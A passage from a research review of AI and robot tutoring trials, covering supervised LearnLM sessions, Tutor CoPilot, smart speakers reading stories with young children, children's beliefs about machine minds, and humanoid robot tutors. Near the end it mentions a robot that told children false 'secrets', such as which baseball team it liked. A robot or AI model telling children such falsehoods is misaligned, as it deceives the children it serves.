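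When asking pupils for consent, the researchers told them that tutors might rely on AI support. The pupils therefore knew more than Georgia Tech's students did in the spring of 2016, but nothing on the screen showed which sessions involved LearnLM. Groot told The 74, an American education news site, that pupils didn't know whether they were talking to a human or a chatbot (*AI tutors, with a little human help, offer 'reliable' instruction, study finds*). However, the researchers never asked pupils to guess, so it is safer to say that nobody found out what they thought. A pupil who spotted an odd sentence could have put it down to the AI support.

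Only 27 pupils answered the survey at the end. They rated the helpfulness of chat at 3.9 out of 5 and of hints at 3.6, a gap that could easily be chance. The ratings can't be used to compare LearnLM with the human tutors, because the same pupil could get either from one session to the next. Groot also reported that pupils had longer conversations with LearnLM. They may have been more interested, or LearnLM may have kept asking questions after they were ready to leave.

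Asking students to guess whether their tutor was a human or a machine would have been awkward to score, because in a LearnLM session the correct answer was "both". The trial is therefore much better evidence about learning than about whether students can detect AI, and its findings on learning apply to a teacher and a model working together.

### A longer trial with a standardised test

The 2025 trial couldn't show whether the effects of LearnLM or human tutors would build up over a term, because pupils switched between the two. Eedi and Google DeepMind ran a larger trial in 2026 to find out. Under Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the plan registered before the trial, each pupil stayed in one of four groups throughout. One group got Eedi's standard videos and practice, another chatted with human tutors, and two chatted with a supervised AI.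 In one of these two AI groups, the AI also received information about the pupil's past work. A human tutor still reviewed every AI message, according to Eedi's *Launched*.

The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports results for 1,179 pupils in ten schools who used Eedi for about half an hour a week over ten weeks. After a mistake, pupils with any kind of tutor answered a similar question correctly 56 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after the standard material. Human and AI tutors were about level. The 74 calls this a shift from 2025, when LearnLM was slightly ahead, but that lead was on the next topic. On further questions about the same topic, LearnLM and human tutors were level in 2025 too.

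Tutoring did not raise scores on Star Maths, a standardised test that 916 of the pupils took before and after the trial. Pupils with the AI tutor scored about the same as those with no tutor. Pupils with human tutors scored slightly lower, probably because they covered less material in more depth.

Ten half-hours of tutoring may have been too few to raise scores on a broad test. In an earlier trial of Eedi's whole platform with 3,448 pupils, there was no clear benefit after six months but a benefit of 0.17 SD after twelve. Under the 2026 plan, the researchers also had only a 59 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two largest groups, so they could have missed a small lasting benefit from a human or an AI. Still, a pupil who gets the next question right has not necessarily learned something that will improve their exam results.

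The extra information about each pupil didn't help much either. Groot had earlier told The 74 that detailed knowledge of what pupils had studied was the key to LearnLM's success. However, the example instructions from 2025 include little about the pupil beyond year group, current performance and a predicted quiz score. They include far more about the misconception, which was probably what the model needed.

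Girls who had a tutor of either kind tended to do slightly better on Star Maths than girls who didn't, while tutored boys did worse than untutored boys, especially with human tutors. The researchers treat this as tentative and suggest that some boys took being pulled into a chat after every mistake as a sign of failure. Because the chat opened automatically, boys could have felt this way whoever was typing.

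### Tutor CoPilot: a human writes and the AI advises

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse arrangement in *Tutor CoPilot*, with human tutors running the conversation and a model advising them. They randomly assigned 783 tutors at FEV Tutor, an online chat tutoring company, to work with or without the model's advice for about seven weeks in spring 2024. The tutors taught mathematics to more than 1,000 pupils at schools in the southern United States that receive federal money to support low-income families.

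A tutor who wasn't sure how to respond to a mistake could press a button and see three suggested replies. The researchers had based these on recordings of experienced teachers thinking aloud about similar mistakes. The tutor could edit a suggestion, ask for another, choose a different teaching strategy or ignore them all. Only tutors saw the tool, so pupils were still talking to the person they thought they were.

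Pupils whose tutors had access to the tool passed the short test at the end of a session 66 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for other pupils (p < .01). Pupils of low-rated tutors gained most, with their pass rate rising from 56 to 65 percent. These figures compare tutors with and without access, whether or not those with access used the tool. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it in a session raised the pass rate by 14 points, which implies that tutors used it in a little under a third of sessions. Tutors with access also asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave less generic praise.

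Pupils rated their tutors almost the same without the tool (4.74 out of 5) as with it (4.77). Their agreement that the tutor cared about how well they did in mathematics was also similar, at 4.31 without the tool and 4.33 with it, and the margin of error on the difference was about 0.10. This is some of the better evidence that AI can help write a teacher's words without making pupils feel less cared for. But the ratings were already close to the maximum, most sessions didn't involve the tool, and pupils changed tutors too often to form much of an opinion of any one of them.

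Some tutors found the suggestions "too smart" for the pupil's age and simplified them. A tutor who pasted them in unchanged might have sounded odd to a nine-year-old, and the ratings would probably have missed this. The benefit to achievement may also be small. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would raise standardised test scores by 0.024 SD, which is far too little for a trial like Eedi's to detect. The tool might still be worthwhile, since it costs about $20 per tutor per year.

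### Taking away the supervisor

Supervising LearnLM saved surprisingly little money. The LearnLM Team tested this after the 2025 trial by having six tutors play pupils while six others taught them. A tutor working alone could manage 2.3 chats at once, each lasting 3.9 minutes, and a tutor supervising LearnLM could manage 3.5 chats of 5.1 minutes. The number of sessions an hour is therefore

alone: 2.3 × 60 / 3.9 ≈ 35

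supervising: 3.5 × 60 / 5.1 ≈ 41

The cost of a session fell from £1.00 to £0.86. Nearly all of the £0.86 was the tutor's pay, and LearnLM cost less than half a penny. A school system short of tutors would gain much more by removing the supervisor, and Groot says keeping an expert in the loop is "not a scalable solution".

The 2025 results don't show that the AI would work without supervisors. FutureEd's *From the Field* says they suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own", but the supervisors changed one draft in four, most often to stop the questioning before a pupil lost patience. Liz Cohen of the American education group 50CAN told The 74 that frustrated pupils, or those with little interest in the work, would give up more readily with an AI tutor, which the supervisors were there to prevent. Comparisons of human tutors with AI tutors working alone have had mixed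 results. *StudentBench* (2026) found them equally effective at preparing students for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, while Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* found the AI tutors less effective. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) reports higher test scores when human tutors supplemented the AI.

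In September 2026, Eedi started a trial in which people do not approve each of the AI's messages. Sharad Goel (2026) registered the plan as *Bridging the Gap*, and it covers about 15,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in 28 UK schools. Goel, a Harvard researcher unconnected with Georgia Tech's Ashok Goel, randomly assigned whole year groups to Eedi or to their usual lessons. With Eedi, the AI opens a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins if the pupil asks for help. The news site The 74 reports that people will also step in when a conversation goes wrong.

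The trial runs until June 2027 and has no results yet. Its main outcome measure is Star Maths, and the researchers will also survey pupils' beliefs about mathematics. The control pupils have their ordinary lessons, with no Eedi tutor, AI or human. A gain would therefore show that the AI tutor and the rest of Eedi's package help together, but not whether a teacher typing the messages would have helped more.

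## Voice assistants with young children: reading partners and classroom speakers

Eedi's pupils had to read the tutor's messages and type replies, which most four-year-olds can't do, but many four-year-olds already talk to a smart speaker at home. Researchers have therefore tested whether a speaker could read a picture book with a child, as a parent or preschool teacher usually does. The usual method is dialogic reading, in which the adult stops to ask questions about the story and responds to the answers. Children generally learn more this way than by just listening.

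### Four ways to hear the same story

In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, Xu, Aubele, Vigil and colleagues (2022) tested 117 children aged three to six at five American childcare centres. The researchers randomly assigned each child to hear the story *Three Bears in a Boat* from an adult or a Google Home Mini speaker, with or without questions along the way. All the children had the printed book in front of them. The adult who asked questions followed the speaker's script, with the same nine questions and feedback.

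After the story, which took about 15 minutes, an experimenter tested how well the child had understood it. The researchers also divided the videos into five-second intervals and counted how many contained talk about the story.

| Who read, and how | Children | Comprehension (out of 23) | Intervals with talk about the story | Intervals with other talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker, with questions | 33 | 11.6 | 13% | 1% |
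| Adult, with questions | 31 | 11.2 | 18% | 2% |
| Adult, no questions | 26 | 9.9 | 9% | 4% |
| Speaker, no questions | 27 | 8.7 | 3% | 1% |

Questions raised comprehension by about 0.5 SD after adjustment for age, vocabulary and experience with voice assistants, with no reliable difference between questions asked by a speaker and those asked by an adult. But each group had about 30 children, so the margin of error on that difference is roughly ±0.3 to 0.4 SD. The experiment is good evidence that a speaker should ask questions and weaker evidence that its questions help as much as an adult's.

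The adult was also at a disadvantage because she was not the child's parent or teacher and had to stick to the script. If a child started talking about his own seashells, a parent could have talked about them before returning to the bears, but the experimenters avoided extending such conversations. Xu and colleagues chose this design so that children in both groups would hear the same words, and they acknowledge that it made the reading less natural. The experiment therefore compares a speaker with an adult following a script, rather than with a parent or teacher reading normally.

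### A reply that depends on the answer

In *Same benefits, different communication patterns* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the speaker's program converted the child's speech to text after each question and sorted the response into one of four categories: correct, incorrect, "I don't know", or anything else, including silence. It then gave feedback written for that category.

The designers had to predict what children would say, so they first tried the program on 20 children. When asked what was going to happen with the weather, children often said it was scary. The designers had expected answers like "stormy" or "rainy", so they taught the program to recognize "scary" too. After three rounds of testing, the program's coding closely matched a human coder's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

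Feedback like this can correct a misunderstanding before the child hears the rest of the story. A child who thinks the bears broke their boat won't understand why they are looking for a seashell. Answering also makes the child put the story into words. In the 2022 analysis, children who talked more about the story understood it better, and this statistically explained part of the improvement in comprehension when the speaker asked questions. However, the researchers didn't control how much each child talked, so understanding the story may have led children to talk more. No group got questions without feedback, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

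The 2021 article also compares how children answered the speaker and the adult. Its group sizes and vocabulary scores match those of the 2022 experiment, so its 90 children were almost certainly in that experiment too, and its similar comprehension result isn't independent confirmation. Children's replies averaged 4.8 words to the adult and 4.0 to the speaker. The lengths were almost the same on easy questions such as "What did the bears break?", but on questions that required an inference or a summary, children gave the adult 7.8 words and the speaker 5.8. They answered about half the questions correctly either way. They pronounced their words slightly more clearly for the speaker, perhaps because they expected it to have trouble understanding them.

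The shorter answers could matter over time. Reading with a child is partly meant to give the child practice in saying complicated things, and a comprehension test right after one story can't show whether a child who gets less of that practice falls behind.

### When the program gets the child's words wrong

Smart speakers can misrecognize words that small children mispronounce, and they can't detect a nod or a pointed finger. In the bear story, such errors probably did limited harm because the speaker usually explained the right answer after reacting to the child's. A child whose words it misrecognized might get an odd reaction but would usually still hear why the bears had stopped at the island.

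An error can do more damage when the child is helping to invent the story. In *I Said Knight, Not Night!*, Li, Thomas and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 71 children aged four to eight to make up stories with either a person or a smart speaker running GPT-4. They counted 105 breakdowns in conversation with the AI and 74 with the person. Unclear or misheard speech caused about 69 of the breakdowns with the AI (66 percent) and about 32 of those with the person (43 percent).

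The children also tried to repair 58 of the 74 breakdowns with the person (78 percent), usually by repeating themselves, but only 45 of the 105 with the AI (43 percent). In nine of those 45 cases, they went along with the machine's mistake, which no child did with the person. For example, when one child said "perhaps", the AI responded as if the word had been "a hat" and asked what colour it was, and the child smiled awkwardly and said, "Yellow."

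Dialogue becomes less useful when the program responds to an answer the child never gave and the child lets it pass, because the child loses both the feedback and the idea. A parent who glanced at the transcript might see a cheerful conversation about a yellow hat and miss the error. Speech recognition has probably improved since this experiment, but fewer errors would not necessarily make children more willing to correct the ones that remain.

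### Language models and real parents

Designers who use a language model no longer have to predict every answer. *ELLA* (2026) describes a storytelling robot for children aged four to six that uses GPT-5 to write a 200-word story around a new word. The model then writes three questions, which the robot asks in a fixed order: an easy one, such as whether the child liked the story, one about a particular event, and one that gets the child to use the new word in another situation. The model generates only the follow-up questions during the session.

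Some recent experiments compare AI with parents instead of scripted experimenters. *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) randomly assigned 67 children aged five to eight, who were learning English as a foreign language, to read an e-book with a parent or a language model. The children who read with the model understood the story better. The two groups did about equally well on vocabulary and retelling, both immediately and in a later test. But parents may be easier to match when they read in a foreign language than when they read in their own. Children reading with the model looked at the book more, while those reading with a parent showed more emotion and talked more about the story. Xu and colleagues also found that children talked more about the story with an adult.

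It is unclear which children benefit most. In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues used the same four conditions as Xu and colleagues with 148 children from poorer families in Beijing. The chatbot's support was comparable to a person's, but the gain in comprehension was for children who already had stronger language skills. *Chatbot versus preservice teacher led reading in primary schools* (2026) compared a chatbot with trainee teachers and reports that the chatbot was particularly helpful to weaker and less motivated readers. A kindergartener may need a certain amount of language to answer the chatbot, while an older child who struggles with reading can usually hold a conversation. This would explain the difference, though nobody has tested it directly.

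In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary* (2024), Ying Xu writes that children repeatedly learned more from talking with a smart speaker than from just listening, and that in some contexts the gains were comparable to those with a human partner.

Longer studies are still small. *AI vs. Parent*, a conference poster from April 2026, followed ten children aged three to seven through 150 home sessions over six weeks. The AI and the parents kept to the lesson plan equally closely, but ten children are too few to show whether one taught as well as the other.

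Parents may also help more by joining in than by leaving the child to read with a robot. In *We are stronger together* (2026), children who read with both a parent and a robot made the largest gains in mathematical vocabulary and number skills, and these gains lasted until a later test. Children who read with only the robot made smaller gains in vocabulary and none in number skills.

### What children believe about the speaker

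A child can know that a voice comes from a machine and still treat the machine as a social partner. In the bear-story experiments, the speaker sat in plain view, although it played a recorded human voice. The children answered it in phrases that mostly fitted the question, much as they answered the adult.

In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) showed 127 American children aged 4 to 11 short videos of the Alexa voice assistant, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, then asked them about each device. The researchers scored the answers from 0 ("no", or "okay" to mistreat the device) to 3 ("a lot").

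| Average score, 0 to 3 | Roomba | Alexa | Nao |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has mental abilities, such as thinking | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| It is wrong to hit it or yell at it | 1.84 | 1.95 | 1.92 |

Neuroscience News overstated the result when it reported that children gave Alexa "high marks" for mental and emotional abilities. A score of 1.06 means roughly that Alexa can think "a little bit". Still, children attributed about as much of a mind to Alexa, a cylindrical speaker, as to a robot with a face, probably because both could speak.

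These beliefs weakened with age. The score for mental abilities fell by about 0.16 points with each year of age, or 1.1 points between the ages of 4 and 11. Older children were also less likely to say that the devices could feel hunger or pain, the questions closest to asking whether they were alive. The odds that a child thought a device could choose to go against its programming fell by 37 percent with each year of age. Most of the children had educated parents and already knew Alexa, so these beliefs might weaken at different ages in other groups.

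The answers about hitting and yelling are harder to interpret because children defended the Roomba almost as strongly as Alexa, even though they thought the Roomba had less of a mind. Some may just have been applying a rule about not breaking things. In *Empathy or Utility*, 80 children aged four to eight said that both people and AI deserve good treatment. They cited needs and feelings for people but gave different reasons for AI.

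In *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?*, Xu, Thomas and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of a partner's body from the effect of how it talks. They had 119 children aged four to eight make up stories with an AI on a speaker, a person in the room, or a hidden person heard through a speaker. The children clearly distinguished the visible person from the AI. The differences between the hidden person and the AI were subtler, and children judged these two by their words and tone of voice. This suggests that young children would find a machine much harder to notice on a phone call than on the table in front of them.

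Believing that something has a mind may also affect how children behave. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, children who were more inclined to see minds in animals, plants and machines tried harder to repair misunderstandings. This link did not differ reliably between the AI and the person.

### Trust when the machine and a person disagree

Children can treat a smart speaker as a partner without believing everything it says. Flanagan and colleagues cite research by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch in which younger children were more willing than older ones to trust a voice assistant for personal information as well as facts. A five-year-old might therefore believe a speaker's answer about a classmate's birthday, even though the device has no obvious source for that information.

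This still doesn't show whom a child would believe if the speaker and a teacher disagreed. In the bear-story experiments, the adult and the speaker gave the same feedback to different children, so no child had to choose. A direct test would give the same child conflicting answers from a person and a machine, and vary which one was right. The yellow hat is only indirect evidence, because the child may have gone along with the speaker to be polite or to get on with the story. Children may also need more than one session to learn how much to trust a device. A project described in Klingenstein Philanthropies' *Harvard Graduate School of Education* will study how AI companions affect young children and their caregivers, and the funder expects it to provide the first causal evidence.

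### A voice agent that joins group work

For older pupils, researchers have started by asking teachers. *Exploring Teachers' Perspectives on Using Conversational AI Agents for Group Collaboration* (Ravi, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 33 teachers, mostly from middle and high schools, worked in groups of three with a voice agent called Phoenix. It ran on a laptop in the middle of the table and used GPT-4.1-mini. To keep Phoenix from responding to everything, a second prompt to the model checked the last eight lines of conversation for whether someone was talking to it. The groups chatted about their favourite fruit and ranked items to save from a sinking ship, then thought of three more items.

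Phoenix was supposed to act as an equal member of the group. Some teachers asked its opinion, but others ignored it or whispered so it wouldn't hear. One compared its interruptions to a "smoke alarm that needed its batteries changed". Several groups used it to settle disagreements, although they also complained that it mostly repeated what they had said. Teachers thought it could give hints to one group while they were busy with another, but worried that pupils would provoke it for fun and then get bored.

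The voice may have influenced these opinions. In *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026), Ravi and colleagues gave Phoenix a British, Indian or African American accent and kept its instructions the same. The 33 teachers match those in the other article so closely that they were probably the same people. When the teachers were asked to draw Phoenix, nine of the ten who heard the British accent drew a piece of technology. Seven of the 11 who heard the Indian accent and five of the six who heard the African American accent drew a human. Two groups had no sound by mistake and read Phoenix's words on the screen, and five of those six teachers drew technology.

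Ratings of Phoenix's competence, manners and personality did not differ reliably between the accents, though the groups were too small to rule out a difference. The drawings are also weaker evidence than they look, because a different researcher ran the groups for each accent and the researcher's manner could have produced the pattern. The ten "British" drawings also came from only three groups, whose members had just talked to one another during the session.

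Phoenix, using the African American voice, got one group's ranking wrong and did not change it after several corrections. The teachers, adults who knew what they had decided, went from asking for its approval to calling it an idiot. A teacher in one of the focus groups said that having such an argument in front of students would undermine a teacher's authority so badly that the computer would probably go out of the window.

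## Humanoid robots as tutors: what controlled studies and school visits found

Robot designers have argued for more than twenty years that a machine with a face and arms would teach better than a voice from a speaker or laptop, because it can look at a child, nod and point at a picture. Some of their robots have needed a lot of hidden help from people.

### Saya and its operator

In May 2009, pupils at Kudan Elementary School in Tokyo heard that a special lecturer was coming to help with their science lesson. The lecturer was Saya, an android (a robot built to look as much like a person as possible), and three men carried it to the podium, according to Reuters' *JAPAN* (2009). Saya had a woman's face on a mannequin's body and had worked as a receptionist before being tried as a teacher. *Android Robot SAYA* (Hashimoto and Kobayashi, 2014) lists six expressions it could make: surprise, fear,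 disgust, anger, sadness and happiness.

A human operator did most of the teaching. The operator watched and listened to the class through cameras from a control room and chose what Saya would say, usually a short sentence with a matching expression, such as "Be quiet!" with an angry face. Saya supplied the face, the voice and some prepared phrases.

Pupils who had a lesson on levers with Saya told the researchers that they enjoyed it, and one of its developers said that some children cried when it scolded them. These reactions are evidence of how children respond to a machine that looks like a teacher, but not of whether it could teach, because an adult was making the decisions. Hashimoto and Kobayashi suggest using Saya as a remote teacher, which fairly describes what it did. A school that used it this way would still need an adult for every lesson and a few more to move the robot.

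### Seven English lessons, with or without the robot

L2TOR, an EU-funded research project, built a tutor that needed much less help. *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots* (Vogt et al., 2019) describes the project's main trial, which taught English words to about 190 Dutch children, mostly five-year-olds, from nine primary schools. The trial used the Nao, the small humanoid that children judged alongside Alexa in the study of machine minds.

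Each child sat on the floor in front of a tablet, with the robot crouching to one side. The lessons covered 34 words for numbers and space, such as "three", "fewer", "behind" and "climbing". A recorded native speaker said a new word, then the robot repeated it and asked the child to say it too. The child then used the word in a game, for example by dragging two elephants into a cage. The seven lessons took 15 to 20 minutes each and were spread over about three and a half weeks.

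The researchers randomly assigned children to four groups. In the first, each time the robot said an English word, it made an "iconic" gesture, one that resembles the word's meaning, such as moving one hand behind the other for "behind". In the second, the robot only pointed. The third group heard the same lessons from the tablet alone. The control group danced with the robot and had no lessons.

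The robot's software also ran the lessons for the tablet-only group, so the researchers hid the robot in a large bag and played its voice through the tablet's speakers. None of the children seemed to notice it, though some were disappointed that their classmates had a robot and they didn't.

The scores below come from *Individual Differences in Children's (Language) Learning Skills* (van den Berghe, Oudgenoeg-Paz and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of the same trial. The final tests took place two to four weeks after the first round.

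| Group | Children | English to Dutch, before lessons (out of 34) | English to Dutch, final test (out of 34) | Dutch to English, final test (out of 34) | Picture test, final (out of 54, guessing gives 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with iconic gestures | 54 | 3.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 30.5 |
| Robot that only pointed | 54 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 29.7 |
| Tablet alone | 53 | 4.0 | 8.6 | 6.8 | 30.3 |
| Control | 32 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 26.0 |

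The lessons had a modest effect. Children who took them could translate four or five more words than before, while the control group gained one or two, perhaps from the tests or from classmates. The researchers detected no added benefit from the robot or its gestures. On the English-to-Dutch test, children with a robot scored about half a word lower than children with only the tablet, with a margin of error of roughly 1.6 words. A benefit of more than about one word in 34 is therefore unlikely, at least for this robot and these lessons.

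Vogt and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction, so they were not looking for a null result. They explain it by suggesting that the children learned mostly from the tablet. Speech recognition was too unreliable for five-year-olds, so the children answered by touching the screen, and that was where they looked. In a pilot, automatic voice detection had led the robot to praise children who had said nothing, or to keep waiting for a child who had already whispered the word. In the trial, a researcher sat behind the child and pressed a button when the child made a sound, and the robot then praised the attempt, whatever the child had said.

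The robot's hands also limited its gestures. The Nao has three fingers on each hand and can only move them together, so it showed "two" with the back of its hand and "three" with its palm. The children saw this at an angle, which may have confused them. The robot gestured every time it said a target word, which slowed the lessons.

The trial compared a tablet alone with a tablet and a robot. It had no group taught by a human teacher, but Vogt and colleagues guess that a teacher following the same script would have got much the same results. They add that a skilled tutor would have adapted to each child, which their robot could hardly do.

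An average effect of zero could hide gains for some children and losses for others. Van den Berghe and colleagues expected the robot to help weaker language learners most, but two signs of weakness gave opposite results on the translation tests. Children who were poor at holding unfamiliar sounds in memory did better with the robot, while children with small Dutch vocabularies did better with the tablet alone. The analysis found no such pattern on the picture test, so schools have little basis for choosing which children should get the robot.

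### What the body adds, averaged over many studies

The Dutch result seems to conflict with a well-known review from the year before, *Social robots for education* (Belpaeme, Kennedy and colleagues, 2018). The review concluded that robots had achieved results similar to human tutoring on restricted tasks, largely because of their physical presence. In a later OECD chapter, Belpaeme gives the review's average learning gain as 0.70 SD, alongside 0.79 for human tutoring compared with ordinary class teaching.

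The findings depend a lot on what the robots were compared with. In *Social robots*, de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier averages mixed very different comparisons. They analyzed these comparisons separately in a meta-analysis of 78 controlled studies with 4,819 participants.

| Comparison | Average difference in favour of the robot (SD) |
|---|---|
| Robot against no training | 0.75 |
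| Robot against an unrelated activity | 0.38 |
| Robot against a screen or other virtual tutor | 0.20 |
| Robot and human teacher together against a human teacher | 0.88 |
| Robot alone against a human teacher | −0.06 |

The robots' average advantage over screens was 0.20, much smaller than the headline figures. The published spread of results implies a margin of error of about 0.15, so the average advantage is probably real. But it may not come from the robot's body, because in three of the four studies with the largest robot advantage, the robot also offered more than the screen, such as a question-and-answer feature or extra apps. In L2TOR, where the robot and the screen gave the same lessons, the advantage disappeared.

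The last row, which bears most directly on replacing teachers, averages 27 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 0.16. De Winter and colleagues conclude from it that replacing a teacher with a robot offers no benefit. A school that can't find a teacher might see the same result as good news, since children learned about as much from the robot. But the lessons were mostly narrow and planned in advance, and results varied considerably between studies. De Winter and colleagues also found that papers written in a more positive tone about robots tended to report larger effects. They single out a Japanese paper that described the robot as being as effective as a human teacher, even though the robot's pupils had done 0.85 SD worse.

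The 0.88 for a robot working with a teacher is less surprising than it looks, because those pupils had both a teacher and a robot, while the comparison group had only a teacher. The robot could run drills and quizzes while the teacher helped individual children. This result may justify buying robots to work alongside teachers, but it doesn't justify replacing them.

In *Heart vs Hard Drive* (2016), Kennedy, Baxter and colleagues had a Nao robot teach 11 children to recognise prime numbers, while a human tutor taught 11 others from the same script, word for word. The human's pupils improved by 2.5 points out of 12 and the robot's by 1.9. That difference could easily be luck (p = .65), so this one small comparison doesn't settle which tutor is better, although the paper's subtitle is that children learn more from a human tutor.

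One child with the human tutor had clearly learned the method but swapped the two categories, and scored 0. If the child had labelled them correctly, the human group's gain would have been about 3.5. The child had asked for clarification, but the tutor refused because the robot couldn't have given any. Refusing kept the comparison fair, but it also removed one advantage of a human tutor, since almost any real teacher would have answered.

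### Attention, distraction and novelty

If a robot's body helps, one likely reason is social presence, the sense that somebody else is there. People tend to concentrate more when they feel watched or accompanied, and children look at something that looks back at them. But the robot's gaze could also distract them from the lesson.

*The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* (Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, 2015) is usually cited as evidence that robot tutors can distract children. British children aged seven and eight learned about prime numbers from a screen or from one of two versions of the Nao robot. The "social" version copied a human tutor by using the child's name, looking back when the child looked at it, and giving extra practice on whatever the child had got wrong. The "asocial" version looked up and away from the child, waved in the middle of sentences and repeated the same few phrases.

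| Tutor | Children | Test before (out of 12) | Test after (out of 12) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 11 | 5.91 | 7.36 | 1.5 |
| Asocial robot | 11 | 6.27 | 8.45 | 2.2 |
| Social robot | 12 | 5.83 | 7.17 | 1.3 |

The experiment doesn't prove that a friendly robot teaches less well, though people often cite it as proof. Only the asocial robot's pupils improved by more than chance would readily explain (p = .027), but one group passing a statistical threshold while another misses it doesn't show that the two groups differ. Kennedy and colleagues did not test the robots' gains against each other. Their figures put the gap at about 0.85 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. The asocial robot also repeated its division tips twice as often (44 times in all against 22), so the two versions differed in their teaching as well as their manners.

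The children's behaviour did differ reliably. During the lesson on primes, while the worked examples were on the screen, they looked at the social robot for 27 seconds per minute and at the asocial one for 17. The researchers and the robot had told the children several times that it was a teacher. Seven of the 11 children with the asocial robot agreed, but only two of the 12 with the social robot did, and the social robot's pupils consistently called it a friend. A warm manner may have weakened the robot's authority, though children who saw it as a teacher learned no more than the others.

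In his later thesis, *The Impact of Robot Tutor Social Behaviour on Children* (2017), Kennedy took a more moderate view. Children generally learned more from robots that used more eye contact, gestures and similar behaviour, but only if these cues were consistent with one another. For example, a robot that leans in attentively but then ignores the child's answer could be worse than one that never leans in.

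The novelty effect makes these results harder to interpret, because most children in these experiments had never encountered a robot. Excitement could help them concentrate or distract them from the English. Van den Berghe and colleagues note that robots have looked better at teaching words in single sessions than over several, whereas vocabulary programmes run by people usually work better with more sessions. Vogt and colleagues gave seven lessons instead of one, partly to get past the novelty effect, and describe a two-week trial in a Japanese school where most children lost interest in the robots.

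Not all longer trials fit this pattern. An earlier meta-analysis cited by de Winter and colleagues found larger effects in programmes of one to four weeks than in shorter ones. But it included studies with no comparison group, and children would learn more in four weeks than in a day even without a robot.

One Japanese team tried to keep children from getting bored with its robot. Over eight weeks, the robot gained new behaviours and told "secrets", such as which baseball team it liked, to children who spent enough time with it. These features may keep children coming back, but the robot's claim to like a team was false.

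### Robots that run on language models

De Winter and colleagues' meta-analysis covers studies from before mid-September 2024, so it includes few robots that could hold an open conversation. The trials since then are small. *Teachy Mini* (2026), from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, describes a language-model robot that taught research methods to 24 participants. Participants thought it behaved more like a responsible tutor than the control robot did, but the two versions did not differ reliably in learning, motivation or willingness to use the robot. With two groups of about 12, only a very large difference would have shown up. Neither group had a human tutor or a plain screen, so the trial can't show what the robot's body or its conversation contributed.

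*A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (2025) took place in an ordinary school and examined whether such a robot is practical there. The paper suggests that a robot could mark pupils without bias about gender, ethnicity or family income. That is doubtful for a robot that uses a language model, because these models learn from text written by people who have those biases.

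Some researchers have children teach the robot. In an early Japanese trial, 17 children aged three to six learned some English verbs from an experimenter and taught others to a small robot that made mistakes. They remembered the verbs they had taught better. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025) also reports better retention when children teach a peer-like robot. A robot suits this role well because its mistakes are useful and nobody expects it to run the class. But it replaces a classmate rather than a teacher, and an adult still has to set up the lesson.

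None of these trials tests whether a language-model robot can do a teacher's work over a term. Schools are buying humanoids without that evidence, as the Salamanca district in New York did in 2026.

### Pepper in an American classroom

Laboratory-style trials usually give one child at a time a task that suits the robot, in a quiet room. *Social robots in a project-based learning environment* (2024) reports a study in a school classroom instead. Gerald LeTendre and Raisa Gray of Penn State College of Education put Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall, into a class of 25 pupils aged 11 to 14 at a public elementary and middle school for a ten-week project. The children could do what they liked with the robot, and no engineers helped it perform. The study relied on weekly observation, video and group interviews. It had no comparison class and did not test learning.

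The pupils were excited at first, and Pepper's novelty helped to engage them in the project. Koons (2023) reports in *Social robots leave students wanting, education researchers find* that the excitement faded when the robot failed to do what they expected. LeTendre writes in The Conversation that Pepper could answer "How old are you?" but not "What age are you?" Some pupils quickly worked out that it had a fixed set of routines, but others kept talking to it as they would to a person and became very frustrated.

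Pepper also couldn't read social situations. Bells, loudspeaker announcements and other people's conversations disrupted its hearing. It couldn't follow several people's faces at once, so it would miss one pupil in a group rolling her eyes, which a teacher would probably notice. It also didn't adapt what it said to the person it was talking to, another thing pupils complained about.

Pepper's body, supposedly its advantage over a tablet, also fell short. The teachers were disappointed that it couldn't bring them coffee, and it seemed less of a social being to the pupils because it couldn't shake hands or find its way across the open parts of the classroom.

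These faults made Pepper useful to study, since pupils had real problems to solve and saw how hard it is to program an ordinary chat. The faults would have mattered much more if Pepper had been in charge of the class. This evidence comes from one robot in one unusually well-equipped school. A language model would probably fix Pepper's trouble with the question about its age, but not the problem with its wheels.

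Children respond much more favourably to Pepper in short, well-prepared sessions. Louie, Christ and colleagues, in *If a Robot was Teaching, Then Everybody Would Definitely Like School Better*, interviewed 20 children in grades three to five after Pepper had taught each of them three science words at a university summer camp. Of the 110 separate points the children made, 79 were favourable, and about a fifth of those were about novelty, including "I've never seen a robot before." But two of the four interview questions asked what had helped the children or what they had liked, and none asked directly what they disliked. The children had also chosen to spend part of their summer at a science and technology camp.

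Children complained most about the robot's movement, especially its staring, but also its jerky arms and repeated pointing. Some liked that the robot always looked at them, but others found it "freaky", especially while they were trying to think of an answer. Tablets don't have this problem, so giving a tutor a body can put some children off as well as hold their attention. One child said that learning from the robot felt different from learning from a person because it was "only programmed" and never changed its words.

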